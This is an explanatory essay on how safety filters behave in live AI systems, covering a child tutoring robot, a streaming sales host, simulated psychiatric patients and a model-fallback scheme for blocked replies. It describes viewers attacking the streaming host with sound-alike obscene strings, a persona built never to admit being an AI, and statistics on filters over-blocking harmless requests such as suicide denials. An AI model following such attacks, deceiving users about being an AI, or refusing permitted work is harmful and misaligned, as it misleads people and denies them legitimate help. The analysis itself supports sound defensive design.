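*ELLA* (Antony, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot with an animated face and moving arms that teaches new words to children aged four to six. Parents choose the words, such as "clumsy" or "permission". The robot tells a roughly 200-word story built around one of them, then asks three questions.

GPT-5 wrote the stories and the three questions in advance, and the research team read all of them before the robot went into a home. GPT-OSS 120B wrote the robot's replies to the child's answers during the conversation, so nobody could review them beforehand. Llama Guard 4 checked those replies instead, and if it found one unsafe, the software prompted GPT-OSS 120B to write a new one.

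Most of what a child heard was therefore as predictable as the Alexa bots' canned replies, but much less repetitive. The drawback is the labour involved, since the team prepared four stories a day for each of ten children over eight days, or 320 in all. At that rate, a company with 10,000 young users would have to read 40,000 stories a day.

Reviewing more questions in advance wouldn't remove the need for live replies. For example, when the robot asked one girl whether she had liked a story about a pink axolotl, she told it not to go to sleep and ran off to fetch her toy axolotl.

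### What a second attempt costs

Regeneration makes the child wait for the same steps twice. If the robot waits *s* seconds to be sure the child has finished, and each attempt takes *g* seconds to write and *c* seconds to check, the delay after *n* attempts is

*s* + *n* × (*g* + *c*) + *v*,

where *v* is the time the synthetic voice takes to start. This assumes that the check finishes before any sound plays. Otherwise the child would hear the unsafe reply first and the replacement second.

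ELLA normally ends the child's turn after 1.5 seconds of silence, or sooner if the words sound complete. The other steps can be estimated from the timings in the voice-agent tutorial described earlier. Writing a 30-word reply (about 40 tokens) would take about 1.7 seconds, checking it with a small general model about half a second, and starting the voice about 0.3 seconds. The total delay would be about 4 seconds with one attempt at a reply, 6.2 with two, 8.4 with three and 10.6 with four.

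An early version of the robot took about ten seconds to answer even without a filter. Children talked over it or lost interest while they waited. The researchers then made the robot detect the end of a speaker's turn faster and start speaking before the audio for its whole reply was ready. Regenerating a reply three times could cancel that improvement.

A second attempt is more likely to fail than the first was, because it answers the same child about the same subject. In the Qwen team's test with mostly harmful prompts, about 14% of replies were still unsafe after up to five rewrites.

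Antony and colleagues mention only the filter's prompt for a new response. A designer also has to decide how many attempts to allow and what to do if they all fail. ELLA's next question has already passed human review, so after one failed rewrite the robot could say "Let's try another question" and ask it. The robot could also show a thinking expression during the wait, so that the child knows it has heard them.

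### What the home study recorded

Ten children had the robot at home for eight days each. On average, they used it on 5.9 of those days and heard 13.9 stories, in sessions of just under six minutes. In a picture test at the end, they recognized an average of 2.8 of their four words, a gain of 2.6. The study had no comparison group, and parents often sat in and helped, so the robot may not account for the whole gain.

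Eight of the nine children who answered a survey liked or loved the robot. The ninth, a four-year-old boy, said "she doesn't want to talk to me". One day a speech-recognition error had kept the robot from telling him another story he had asked for, and on the last day it told him only a goodbye story. He took a technical fault personally, and a young child could easily take a filter rejection the same way.

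The robot also missed answers, interrupted children and sometimes implied that a correct answer was wrong, for example by replying "Nice try!" A safety filter would pass such a reply because it contains nothing unsafe.

The results don't include how often Llama Guard blocked a reply, although the robot kept transcripts and system logs. The robot used four follow-up strategies, such as offering the child a simpler choice, a total of 682 times. In an earlier test, Llama Guard rejected 1.83% of harmless prompts. At that rate, it would have blocked about 12 of 682 replies, but the test used different material, so the real number could be much higher or lower.

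Even a log with no blocks wouldn't prove much. If the true rate were *r*, the chance of seeing none in 682 replies would be

(1 − *r*)^682,

which is still 5% when *r* is 0.44%. At that rate a child would run into a block about once every 46 stories. A study of ten children is big enough to show whether they enjoy the robot, but too small to show how it behaves when its filter makes a rare mistake.

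### A robot that corrects itself on the next turn

In *More than Chit-Chat*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2024) tried correcting a language model in a way that usually adds no delay. They wanted Jibo, an 11-inch tabletop robot, to make small talk, which language models do badly because they talk too long and keep offering help.

One copy of GPT-3.5 spoke for the robot and a second copy, called the observer, monitored it. Software scored each reply for length, tone, level of detail and coherence, and looked for offers of help. The tone score, for example, was

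*C* = *H* × *w*ₕ + (*s*₁*w*₁ + … + *sₙwₙ*) / *n*,

where *H* is the sentiment of the whole reply, each *s* is the sentiment of one sentence, and each *w* is a weight. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and the observer treated anything at or below −0.75 as too negative.

When a reply missed the mark, the observer wrote an instruction for the speaking model, such as to aim for a more lighthearted tone. It could deliver the instruction in two ways:

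- Implicit feedback: the robot says the flawed reply anyway, and the model follows the instruction from the next turn on.
- Forced feedback: the model has to rewrite the reply before the robot speaks, up to three times.

In 50 typed conversations, the observer gave implicit feedback on 106 of 250 replies and forced feedback on 14, which led to 23 rewrites. So 88% of its corrections added no waiting time for the user.

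The observer enforced manners rather than safety. Implicit feedback would be a poor response to a dangerous reply, because the user still hears the reply. A companion paper, *A Grounded Observer Framework for Establishing Guardrails for Foundation Models* (2024), gives each rule a setting for how strictly to apply it. An operator could let a slightly cold reply through with a note for next time but always block instructions for self-harm. The small-talk robot also used a random factor to limit forced feedback and save time, which is fine for a rule against long-windedness but not for a safety rule.

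Raters found the observed model's typed replies closer to human small talk than those of GPT-3.5 alone. They judged length, tone, detail and coherence, the four qualities the observer enforced, so the result mainly shows that the corrections worked as intended.

Tests with the robot itself are better evidence of naturalness. Twenty-five people talked to it both with and without the observer. Without the observer, 21 complained about what the robot said, and one compared the experience to "speaking to a wall". With the observer, 23 called the replies relevant, human-like or natural. Another 100 people watched videos of five of the participants and rated the robot 1.5 points higher for naturalness, on a ten-point scale, when it used the observer.

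All five people who commented on the plain robot's delays disliked them, using words such as "awkward", while all six who commented on the observed robot's delays liked them, using words such as "thoughtful". Several people who watched the videos also liked the irregular pauses, some of which came from forced rewrites. These numbers are small, and the observed robot's better replies may have made people more forgiving. But if listeners judge a pause partly by what follows it, they may forgive the wait for a regenerated reply when the reply is good, and resent an equally long wait for a stock refusal.

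### Ottilie: talking through the delay

Chen (2026), in *Ottilie*, describes an animated sales host built for Chinese beauty streams, where hosts talk for hours while viewers type questions. The company behind it, ModelsLive, later put an English-speaking version on Twitch to promote its own software. It runs with no human operator.

Chen estimates that an answer can take about two seconds before the session loses its flow. Ottilie started speaking after 1.6 seconds on a powerful graphics chip in the lab. On the cheaper chip that runs the Twitch channel, viewers wait about ten seconds, down from about 40 in the first test broadcast. Regenerating a blocked reply would add at least eight seconds.

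Narration covers much of this delay:

1. While the model prepares an answer, the host continues with narration that the model wrote slightly ahead of time. If the model is busy or fails, the host uses one of 195 short segments from a curated collection.
2. When the first sentence of the answer is ready, the software discards the waiting narration and fades out the current sentence over 150 milliseconds.
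3. The host reads the viewer's message aloud and answers it.

Reading the message aloud makes a late answer easier to follow, since other viewers may have forgotten the question. It also fills what would otherwise be a pause, and the audience hears the host address a viewer as a human host would.

The same arrangement can hide a filter rejection. If the filter drops a viewer's message, the host keeps talking. The viewer gets no answer, but on a busy stream many messages go unanswered anyway. In a private conversation, the system has to acknowledge the person who is waiting. A caller to a helpline would find it bizarre if the agent ignored a question and kept talking about its products.

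Making Ottilie faster removed another safeguard. In the lab, the model wrote six candidate replies and software picked the best, so a filter could have rejected one without causing a delay. The Twitch version sends each sentence to the synthetic voice as soon as the model completes it. That leaves no time to compare six finished replies, so the live host presumably has no alternative ready when the filter blocks something. If the filter blocks the second sentence of a reply, viewers have already heard the first.

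### The first night's hostile viewers

On the first night, several accounts tried to make Ottilie say something obscene. Some sent strings that meant nothing in writing but sounded profane when the synthetic voice read them aloud. Others used no banned words but asked the host to repeat a phrase many times or talk sexually.

Chen set AutoMod, Twitch's own message filter, to its strictest level and replayed three of the trap messages. AutoMod stopped none of them because it checks what a message means in writing, and the harm in these messages came from how they sounded when Ottilie said them aloud.

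Chen added two filters. An input gate drops unsafe messages before they reach the model. An output gate checks everything that the audience could hear, including the model's replies, fallback lines, messages read aloud and viewers' names. The gates use several kinds of rule:

- For long banned terms, the software removes everything except letters before it looks for a match, so spaces and punctuation can't disguise a word.
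- For short terms, it matches only whole words. An earlier rule that looked for a three-letter term anywhere in the text also removed harmless messages containing "join".
- For requests, it looks for patterns such as "say this 50 times", whatever the phrase is.

These rules still check spelling, so a new string that only sounds obscene could get through until someone adds it to the list. A developer could catch more of these strings by running speech recognition on the synthetic voice's audio before playing it and filtering the transcript. That would add a delay, but narration could fill part of it.

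The output gate also protects the character. Ottilie plays an employee with a difficult boss and never admits to being an AI, so the gate blocks technical words such as "model" and "input". This will sometimes cause false positives, so a viewer who asks which model of microphone to buy may not get an answer.

To handle floods of messages, rate limits allow each viewer one reply every 30 seconds and let at most three replies wait in the queue, newest first. These limits stop one account from taking over the show, but a group still could. Each reply takes eight to ten seconds, so Ottilie can give only three or four in 30 seconds, and four persistent accounts could fill nearly all of its time if their messages passed the input gate. The newest-first rule does let an ordinary viewer's later message move ahead of theirs in the queue.

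The last safeguard is a timeout that abandons a reply after 45 seconds. In an early version, a stalled model could have silenced the host indefinitely. When the graphics chip ran out of memory during a later broadcast, one viewer got no answer, but the show continued.

Chen presents all this as experience from running the channel, not as an experiment, and doesn't count how many messages the gates blocked or how many of the blocked messages were harmless.

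### Why the fallback needs a filter too

A fallback line that a person wrote in advance still needs checking if part of it is filled in live. For example, the line might be "Thanks for the question, [name], but let's talk about something else." A viewer can choose a name that sounds obscene when spoken, so a line meant to avoid an offensive reply could itself be offensive. An operator can review the fixed words once, but has to check any part that comes from a user or a model each time.

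Neuro-sama, an AI character that streams on Twitch, avoids this problem by saying "Filtered" in its usual synthetic voice when a filter blocks its words. This repeats nothing from a user, and the audience knows what happened. It would sound absurd on a helpline, but Neuro-sama's viewers enjoy its glitches and know that it's a machine.

The fallback works only when the filter catches the problem. *AI VTuber Neuro-sama Banned From Twitch After Holocaust Denial Comment* (Morrissy, 2023) reports that someone asked the character about the Holocaust during a stream on December 28, 2022, and it answered "I'm not sure if I believe it". Twitch banned the channel for two weeks in January. Many people blamed that remark, though the character's creator, a programmer known as Vedal, said Twitch hadn't specified a reason.

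Vedal had already improved the filters by then. The AI Incident Database quotes him saying the character "will not talk about the Holocaust". Blocking the whole subject prevents another denial, but it also stops the character from saying that the Holocaust happened.

The AI sitcom *Nothing, Forever* was a parody of the American comedy *Seinfeld* that ran day and night on Twitch, with dialogue from Davinci, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. In February 2023 Davinci began to fail, and the show's makers switched to a less capable fallback model, Curie, to stay on the air. The main character then performed a stand-up routine with transphobic and homophobic remarks, and Twitch suspended the show for 14 days.

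Accounts of the filter's role differ. Vice's *AI-Generated ‘Seinfeld’ Show Banned on Twitch After Transphobic Standup Bit* quotes a staff member who said OpenAI's moderation tools had worked with Davinci but "were not successful with Curie". Silberling (2023), in *Twitch suspends AI-generated Seinfeld parody over transphobic jokes*, reports that the makers made a mistake with the content filter. According to Shaver, in *AI Seinfeld banned on Twitch over transphobic jokes*, the makers wrongly believed they were using OpenAI's tools correctly and planned to add a second filter. 404 Media's *‘This…Is Horrible’* later described the backup as having no content moderation.

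The makers' later admission of a mistake is more believable than the first explanation, which came within hours. If they had set up the filter wrongly from the start, Davinci may have been producing acceptable dialogue with little or no help from it, and nobody would have noticed until a worse model took over. Weeks of clean output can't show that a filter is working, so an operator has to test it with something it should block.

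A backup can add a lot of risk even if a show rarely uses it. Suppose the main model and its filter let through one harmful line in 10,000, an unfiltered backup produces one in 100, and the show uses the backup for 1% of its lines. The overall rate is

0.99 × 1/10,000 + 0.01 × 1/100 ≈ 2/10,000.

The backup runs for 1% of the airtime but produces half of the harmful lines, doubling the total. The makers of *Nothing, Forever* responded by ruling out Curie as a future backup. But a backup model can work well if the operator filters and tests it as carefully as the main one. Anthropic now switches models on purpose when a filter blocks a reply.

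Each extra check can also block the fallback. If the filter blocks the model's reply and then the apology for it, the audience hears nothing. The last fallback therefore needs to be one that can't fail in the same way, such as a fixed, reviewed line with no names in it, or one of Ottilie's curated segments that the operator has already run through the current filter.

The operator also needs an alarm in case the whole chain stops. In October 2023, *Nothing, Forever* got stuck in a loop, and two of its characters stood silently in front of a refrigerator for about four days.

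## Simulated patients whose answers about suicide are removed

A simulated patient is a language model that plays someone with an illness. Trainee clinicians practise on it, and researchers use it to test AI therapists. It can't ignore an interviewer's question about suicide and keep talking, as a live-stream host could. In a study from November 2026, a cloud platform's filter blocked only 0.27% of the prompts in the main experiments but removed most of one model's answers to the question about suicide.

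### What the practice is for

Medical schools have long used actors to play patients so that students can make mistakes without hurting anyone, but actors are expensive and hard to schedule. *PatientHub* (2026), a toolkit for building simulated patients, presents them as a low-risk alternative that trainees can practise with as often as they like. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) uses simulated patients to look for dangerous behaviour in AI therapists.

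A simulated patient that can't mention self-harm is of little use for training or testing. Trainees have to learn to ask about suicide and respond to the answer, and testers need to know whether an AI therapist detects the danger.

The best evidence on training comes from CARE, a practice system developed at Stanford. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to typed practice with simulated patients, with or without AI feedback on their replies. The feedback group improved by 0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations at asking questions and reflecting back what the patient had said. The group without feedback didn't improve at either, and its empathy fell by about half a standard deviation.

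The researchers think the trainees learned from how the patients reacted. The patients consistently doubted suggestions, so trainees made fewer. But the patients responded no differently when trainees showed empathy, so trainees without feedback gradually stopped showing it. If that is right, a simulated patient whose answer is removed whenever someone mentions suicide could teach trainees not to ask about it, though neither CARE study tested this.

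In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) tested CARE in a psychotherapy course, where 25 students practised aloud for five weeks. Students found the review after each session most useful when it combined AI feedback with questions about particular replies (5.90 out of 7, against 4.61 for the most basic review). However, they asked fewer strong questions in the next session, according to an automated measure.

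Both studies measured skill in practice conversations, which may not carry over to the clinic. Mental-health professionals found that another simulator, *SimAI* (2026), produced realistic patients, but that doesn't show that practising on them improves real clinical encounters.

One of the patients in the course was Katrina, a 24-year-old with depression. She is instructed to play down her suicidal thoughts, joke about them, and avoid explicit language unless the student prompts her. She therefore speaks most plainly just after the student asks the right question. A filter that reacts to explicit language would cut her off at that moment.

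### Seventeen models as patients

In *The Average Patient* (2026), researchers at the University of Notre Dame and Simon Fraser University asked whether simulated psychiatric patients answer like real people. They had 17 models fill in the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. The ninth item covers thoughts of death or self-harm. The models also completed questionnaires on anxiety, trauma, eating disorders and other conditions.

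Most prompts specified how severe the simulated patient's illness was, and some also warned that questionnaires contain checks for exaggeration. The researchers compared each model's answers with those of real people with the same total score. For the PHQ-9, most of these people came from a US health survey of 41,714 adults.

The simulated patients were far too alike. Among people with fairly high scores, 47–62% reported all of the first eight symptoms, while all eight appeared in at least 99% of every model's responses.

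The researchers also interviewed patients played by seven of the models. The interviews followed a fixed script with one question per symptom, and another model rated the transcript. Each model did 80 "free" interviews, in which it was told only how severe the patient's depression was. To ask about suicide, the interviewer explained that some people who feel low think they would be better off dead, or think of hurting themselves, and then asked, "Have you had thoughts like that?"

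In six of the models, the simulated patient disclosed suicidal thoughts in 75% to 97.5% of free interviews. The seventh, Llama-3.3, ran on Microsoft's cloud platform, whose filter removed its answer in 63 of 80 interviews (78.8%).

### How a low average hides the loss

The 0.27% is the share of questionnaire prompts that the input filter blocked (75 of 27,785), while the 78.8% is the share of answers to one interview question that the filter removed after Llama had written them.

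Even among the questionnaires, 68 of the 75 blocks fell on one kind of prompt, which described mild depression and warned about exaggeration. Five OpenAI models received 250 such prompts between them, and the filter blocked 27%. It blocked only seven of the other 27,535 questionnaire prompts, or 0.03%. Oddly, it passed every PHQ-9 prompt that described severe depression.

The prompts within each group differed only in the order of the questions, but the filter passed one order and blocked another. Their scores were probably so close to the threshold that reordering the questions could push them over it.

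The 0.27% also leaves out questionnaires that the researchers added later. One covered eating disorders, which Microsoft includes in its self-harm category. On that questionnaire, the filter blocked 53 to 58 of 450 prompts for each OpenAI model, or about 12%.

For the free interviews, the block rate depends on which answers one counts:

| Answers counted | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's answers about suicide | 63 of 80 | 78.8% |
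| Llama's answers to the other eight questions | 12 of 640 | 1.9% |
| All of Llama's answers | 75 of 720 | 10.4% |
| All seven models' answers | 75 of 5,040 | 1.5% |

A large service would dilute the loss much further. If one reply in 300 answered a question like this, and the filter removed 78.8% of those replies and nothing else, its overall block rate would be

78.8% / 300 ≈ 0.26%.

An operator who saw only that figure would have no reason to worry. To find this kind of failure, operators need block rates for each topic, and preferably for each question the product must be able to ask.

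### Eight denials

The filter blocked some denials of suicidal thoughts as well as disclosures. When the researchers tested eight denials, it blocked all four that restated the question, such as "No, I have never had thoughts that I would be better off dead", and passed all four that didn't name the thoughts.

Microsoft's medium level covers wishes and fantasies about suicide, and a denial expresses neither, so those four blocks were false positives. The filter seems to have flagged the words without accounting for the "No". It had apparently passed nearly the same words in the interviewer's question, since Llama answered it.

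Under Microsoft's definitions, severity ratings should depend on context. Microsoft rates self-harm terms in medical or educational text as safe, and a fictional character's suicide plans as low severity, which the default filter allows. The interview prompt told Llama that it was playing a patient in a clinician-training simulation. Either the filter checked Llama's reply without that instruction, or the instruction had too little effect on the rating.

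Eight sentences can't settle which. They do suggest that wording matters: if the filter had picked four of the eight at random, the chance of this exact split would be 1 in 70. But they say little about how often each kind of denial gets through. A filter that blocked only 47% of the explicit denials would still block four in a row about 5% of the time, because

0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05.

By the same calculation, a filter that blocked 53% of the vaguer denials would let four in a row through equally often. The test also included no disclosures. A better test would compare the scores of the same sentences when sent alone, after the interviewer's question, and with a statement that the conversation is a training exercise.

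If the pattern does hold, it is awkward for training, because a simulated patient could say "no, not really", which a good clinician would follow up, but couldn't give the clear denial that might settle the matter.

### What a missing answer does

When a filter removes a simulated patient's answer during a live interview, the trainee has to interpret the silence. One trainee who asks about suicide may take it for a hesitant "yes", while another may take it for "no" and move on. Both would be responding to the filter, so any feedback on their next reply would concern a reply based on a misunderstanding. A stock apology would avoid the ambiguity, but it would not sound like a patient.

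The damage to research data is harder to see. The blocked questionnaire prompts did fairly little harm, because the filter acted before the model had answered, and the order of the questions didn't affect the answers. In the interviews, the filter checked each answer after the model had written it, so whether an answer went missing depended on what the simulated patient had said. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", and collecting more interviews doesn't fix the problem.

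Software can easily turn a missing answer into a false one. The model that rated the transcripts had to give each of the nine symptoms a whole-number score, using only what the patient had said. A program that overlooked Azure's signal for a blocked reply could pass on an empty answer, and the rater might well score it as zero. The rater could then have counted at most 17 of Llama's 80 patients (21%) as having suicidal thoughts, and the filter would have made Llama's patients appear far less suicidal than those of the other models.

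Dropping the blocked answers introduces a different error. The filter removed 63 of the 80 patients' answers. Suppose, for illustration, that 68 patients disclosed suicidal thoughts and 12 denied them, and that the filter removed 58 disclosures and five denials. The remaining ten disclosures and seven denials would give a disclosure rate of 59%, when the true rate was 85%. With 63 answers missing, the true rate could lie anywhere in a range 79 percentage points wide.

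The filter also affected the other eight symptoms. The researchers excluded nine of Llama's free interviews because answers about those symptoms were missing. On a measure of how much patients differed from one another, the remaining 71 scored between 0.48 and 0.82, depending on the rater. When the researchers put the nine back and had the rater guess the missing answers, the scores rose to between 0.91 and 1.16. Real people with the same totals scored at least 4.65, so the main finding still holds, but the filter may have made Llama's patients look more alike than they were.

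Five graduate students also rated 64 transcripts to check the model's ratings. The researchers chose transcripts with no filtered answers, so any free interviews with Llama came from the minority in which the filter had not removed its answer about suicide.

### Settings, records and omissions

*The Average Patient* leaves suicidality blank for Llama and reports only the other eight symptoms. That is much better than guessing, but it drops the question a clinician would least want to skip. The omission may be acceptable in a study of how much patients vary, but not in a test of whether an AI therapist notices suicidal patients.

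Changing the filter's settings would keep the answers from being removed. Developers can raise the self-harm threshold to high, which should let through a patient's wish to die or denial of suicidal thoughts if the filter rates it medium, while still blocking suicide methods and glorification. Turning the filter off requires Microsoft's approval. Microsoft turned down a request from one customer, who posted about it as nonplasmic (2025) in *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*. The rules for models like Llama may be looser. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* describes a switch that turns filtering off for individual models that customers rent from its catalogue. Llama is also an open model, so a university with suitable hardware could run it without the platform's filter.

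A project that loosens the platform's filter can add its own. A filter built for one training tool can allow "I think about dying" and still block a description of a suicide method. *Beyond Prompt* (2026), which simulates patients with cognitive impairment, used a keyword filter to protect the people talking to them from offensive material. For simulated patients with more severe impairment, a filter based on a language model caught every harmful reply in the sample.

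Developers could also instruct the patient not to repeat the question's wording. That might get more answers past the filter, but it would train students on patients who never speak plainly about suicide.

Whatever the filter settings, researchers should record when a reply was blocked. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) counts an Azure block as a refusal but flags that the provider's filter caused it, so later researchers can separate blocks from the model's own refusals. Counting blocks as refusals suits a study of whether harmful requests get answered, but in a patient interview it would wrongly suggest that the patient had declined to talk.

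A training tool could do something similar during the session by pausing the role-play, telling the student that a filter removed the answer, and supplying a reviewed summary of what the patient would have said. This works best if the developer has decided in advance whether the patient has suicidal thoughts. When the researchers gave simulated patients a real person's symptoms to act out, the interviews with the four other models tested correctly conveyed whether suicidal thoughts were present every time.

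### Why a platform might keep the strict default

The platform can't verify that a conversation is a simulation. Anyone can type "this is clinical training", including someone in crisis who asks a chatbot to play a suicidal friend. A moving account of wanting to die could seriously harm that person. In *The Average Patient*, no output reached a user, but the filter couldn't detect this.

Suppose a fraction *q* of such conversations involve a person at risk, letting the reply through does harm *H* in those cases, and blocking it costs *C* in the others. Blocking is the better policy when

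*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *C*.

If *H* is 1,000 times *C*, that is true whenever more than about one conversation in 1,000 involves someone at risk. A spoiled practice session matters far less than a death, so a strict default is easy to defend even if most of its blocks are mistakes.

The calculation assumes that blocking an answer prevents the harm, but it may not, and removing a denial of suicidal thoughts protects nobody. Judd, Vaz and Paeth (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, warn that a chatbot can do harm by assisting a suicidal act or by withdrawing when someone expresses risk, because the person may feel abandoned or stop seeking help. A strict filter therefore needs a fallback that offers support when it blocks a reply.

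A more permissive filter isn't necessarily better at telling harmful text from acceptable text either. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three filters on 258 counselling transcripts. OpenAI's flagged 2% and Google's 1%, so they would rarely have interrupted, but they caught only 9% and 3% of the harmful counsellor replies. Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%, mostly because it treats specialized advice as unsafe. It caught 34% of the harmful replies, but its reported accuracy implies that it also flagged about 32% of the acceptable ones, so it did hardly better than chance. The researchers advise against simply weakening safeguards and suggest adding checks designed for mental health.

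The strict default makes the most sense for unknown users. A platform can't recognize a training exercise from one sentence, but it can check who runs an account and what the product is for, then approve a looser setting for that product. Students can be in crisis too, so the tool should still check what they say about themselves and, if necessary, interrupt the role-play to offer help.

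## Claude: handing a blocked reply to another model

A strict filter does less damage if the people it blocks by mistake still get an answer. Since June 2026, Anthropic has paired its strongest models with filters that can pass a blocked request to a less capable Claude model. This model fallback keeps most conversations going, but it moves the user to a weaker model, sometimes in the middle of a reply and usually for the turns that follow.

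### Why a weaker model may answer

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use because it is so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In its launch announcement, Anthropic says that separate filters, which it calls classifiers, make Fable 5 safe enough for the public. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs). Another filter covers the development of frontier language models.

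Anthropic matches its filters to each model's abilities, as it describes in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The table shows which model answers a request that the strongest models' filters would catch.

| Subject of the request | User chose Fable 5 or 5.1 | User chose Opus 5.5 | User chose Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
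| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with both good and dangerous uses | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Frontier model development | An Opus model | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |

Opus 5.5 is better at biology than Opus 5, so Anthropic gave it filters like Fable 5's. When these filters stop Opus 5.5 from answering a virology question, the question goes to Opus 5, which has a narrower biology filter and may answer it.

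Handing a blocked reply to a weaker model makes sense only if the weaker model's answer is less dangerous. As with simulated patients, the choice depends on how the likely harm from misuse compares with the harm to honest users, which a fallback reduces. Suppose misuse of the stronger model's answer would do 1,000 units of harm and the weaker model's answer is harmless. If an outright refusal does an honest user 10 units of harm, blocking is justified when more than about 1% of requests come from people who would misuse the answer. If receiving the weaker answer does an honest user only 1 unit of harm, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. An operator with a good second model can therefore block replies on much weaker suspicion.

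Attempts to extract a model's private reasoning are an exception. For these, Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* recommends no second model and advises changing the prompt instead.

### One streamed reply, step by step

Suppose a chat application asks Fable 5 how to secure a web server, and the cybersecurity filter blocks the reply after two paragraphs. If the developer hasn't set up a fallback, the stream ends with the stop reason "refusal", Anthropic's term for a filter rejection. Anthropic tells developers to discard the two paragraphs. The response also contains a category, in this case "cyber", and a sentence the application can show the user. Anthropic's example is "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." The other categories cover biology, frontier model development, extraction of reasoning and general harms, and some rejections have no category.

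If the developer has turned on fallback, the two paragraphs stay:

1. Anthropic's software closes the unfinished block of text.
2. It inserts a marker that names the first model, the second model and the category.
3. It gives the second model the conversation and the text written so far.
4. The second model continues from there in the same stream.
5. The data at the end of the stream list both attempts.

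The user therefore doesn't see text vanish the way users of Bing Chat and DeepSeek did. But anything harmful in the fragment also stays on the screen.

The second model also has to finish a reply it didn't plan. It receives the first model's text but not its private reasoning. If Fable 5 had written "There are three ways to do this" and described one, Opus 4.8 would have to come up with the other two. Those might be good, but they may not be the ones Fable 5 would have given.

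In a voice application, the caller might not notice the switch between models. The same synthetic voice would read both models' text, and the text is usually generated faster than it is spoken. If 100 characters are still unspoken, the second model has nearly seven seconds to start before the caller hears a gap.

When the filter blocks a reply before any output, the marker comes first and the second model writes the whole reply. The reply therefore has one author, but the user waits for both the blocked attempt and the start of the new one. On a call, that extra time is silence right after the caller's question, when people are most likely to interpret a pause as reluctance.

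An application that doesn't stream gets only finished replies. If the filter blocks Fable 5 halfway through one, Anthropic's software drops the partial text, and the second model starts again without seeing it. Suppose Fable 5 writes for ten seconds before the block and Opus 4.8 needs fifteen for a full answer. The user sees an empty screen for 25 seconds and then gets a coherent reply. With streaming, the user would have had text to read for most of that time, but the reply would consist of two models' text joined in the middle.

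Anthropic charges for text that a model wrote before a block, even if nobody sees it. When a filter blocks a request before any output, Anthropic charges only if the category is biology, frontier development or extraction of reasoning, where it measures few false positives. The absence of cybersecurity from this list suggests that the cybersecurity filter produces more false positives.

### What the block leaves behind

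Anthropic's filters check everything the model reads, including earlier messages, files and search results. If the content that triggered a filter stays in the conversation, it keeps triggering the filter even after the user has moved on to something harmless.

The sample program in Anthropic's streaming guide deletes the whole conversation after a rejection. This is simple and reliable, but it's a bad way to treat a user who has spent half an hour explaining a problem. If the user then asks about "the second option", the model no longer has any record of the options.

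Model fallback avoids the reset because the second model can use the full history. To avoid a block on every turn, Anthropic records which model answered and sends later turns directly to that model for about an hour. The record contains a hash (a short code computed from the conversation so far) and the model's name, but none of the messages. Editing an earlier message would change the hash, so the application would presumably try the stronger model again.

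Staying with the second model keeps the conversation's style consistent and saves the user from waiting for two models on each turn. But one false positive can affect an hour of unrelated work. Someone who asks Fable 5 about a toxin in a detective novel and then wants help with a spreadsheet may get the spreadsheet help from Opus 5. After the hour, the application may try Fable 5 again with the toxin still in the history, which will probably trigger the filter again.

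Later turns that go straight to the second model carry no marker, because no filter blocked them. A developer who counts markers will therefore underestimate how many replies come from the weaker model.

If the second model is overloaded or has reached its usage limit, Anthropic returns the original rejection and may suggest another model to try. Refusals could therefore increase at busy times even though the filter hasn't changed. If the second model's own filter blocks the request, the request goes to the next model. Developers can list up to three, and if all of them block the request, the user gets the last one's rejection. Only a filter rejection triggers a fallback, so an overload on the first model doesn't.

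Since a rejection counts as a successful response, a monitor that tracks only errors will miss it. Anthropic advises developers to count rejections and fallback answers separately and to set an alarm on the difference, which is the number of rejections that got no answer from a second model.

### What users of the Claude apps see

Automatic switching is on by default in Anthropic's own apps, but developers who build on the models have to turn it on. Users see a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the reply shows which model wrote it. The model menu then stays on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation. Users can switch back at any time, but the filter may block them again unless they edit the message that triggered it. They may also get a notice about something they never typed, such as a passage in a file.

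Users can turn off the setting "Switch models when a message is flagged". A block then pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message or send it to a weaker model. This would suit a user who wants Fable 5's answer or none, such as someone comparing models. For most conversations the default is better, because the user gets an answer without doing anything.

If Opus also blocks the request, the user can edit the message and try again. Organizations that do legitimate security or life sciences work can apply for verified access with looser filters.

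Anthropic's help page and developer guide cover Fable 5 and 5.1 but do not mention the newer Fable 5.2, so the fallback models and notices described here may not apply to it.

### Blocked at "hello"

At launch, Anthropic said the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Many users still triggered them with trivial questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" caused a switch to Opus 4.8. The same happened to a Business Insider reporter who asked simple questions about cancer, including how misinformation about it spreads online (*Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity*, 2026). Osmani, a software engineer, was switched away from Fable 5 while working on a statistics calculator for clinical trials.

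*It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes a customer's report of a block in a session where the user had typed only "hello!" and the model had read no files. Something else in the session, such as the application's own instructions, may have triggered the filter, but the report doesn't show whether it did.

These complaints are consistent with the 5% figure, which counts sessions rather than requests. Small rates per request add up over a session. If blocks were independent, a rate of 0.26% per request would affect 5% of sessions with 20 requests each. With 100 requests, which a long programming session could easily reach, a rate of 0.05% would be enough. A company could truthfully say that the same filter blocks 0.05% of requests or affects 5% of sessions. Real blocks cluster by subject, so the rate per request would be higher than these estimates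 for the same share of sessions, and a biologist would meet far more blocks than a novelist.

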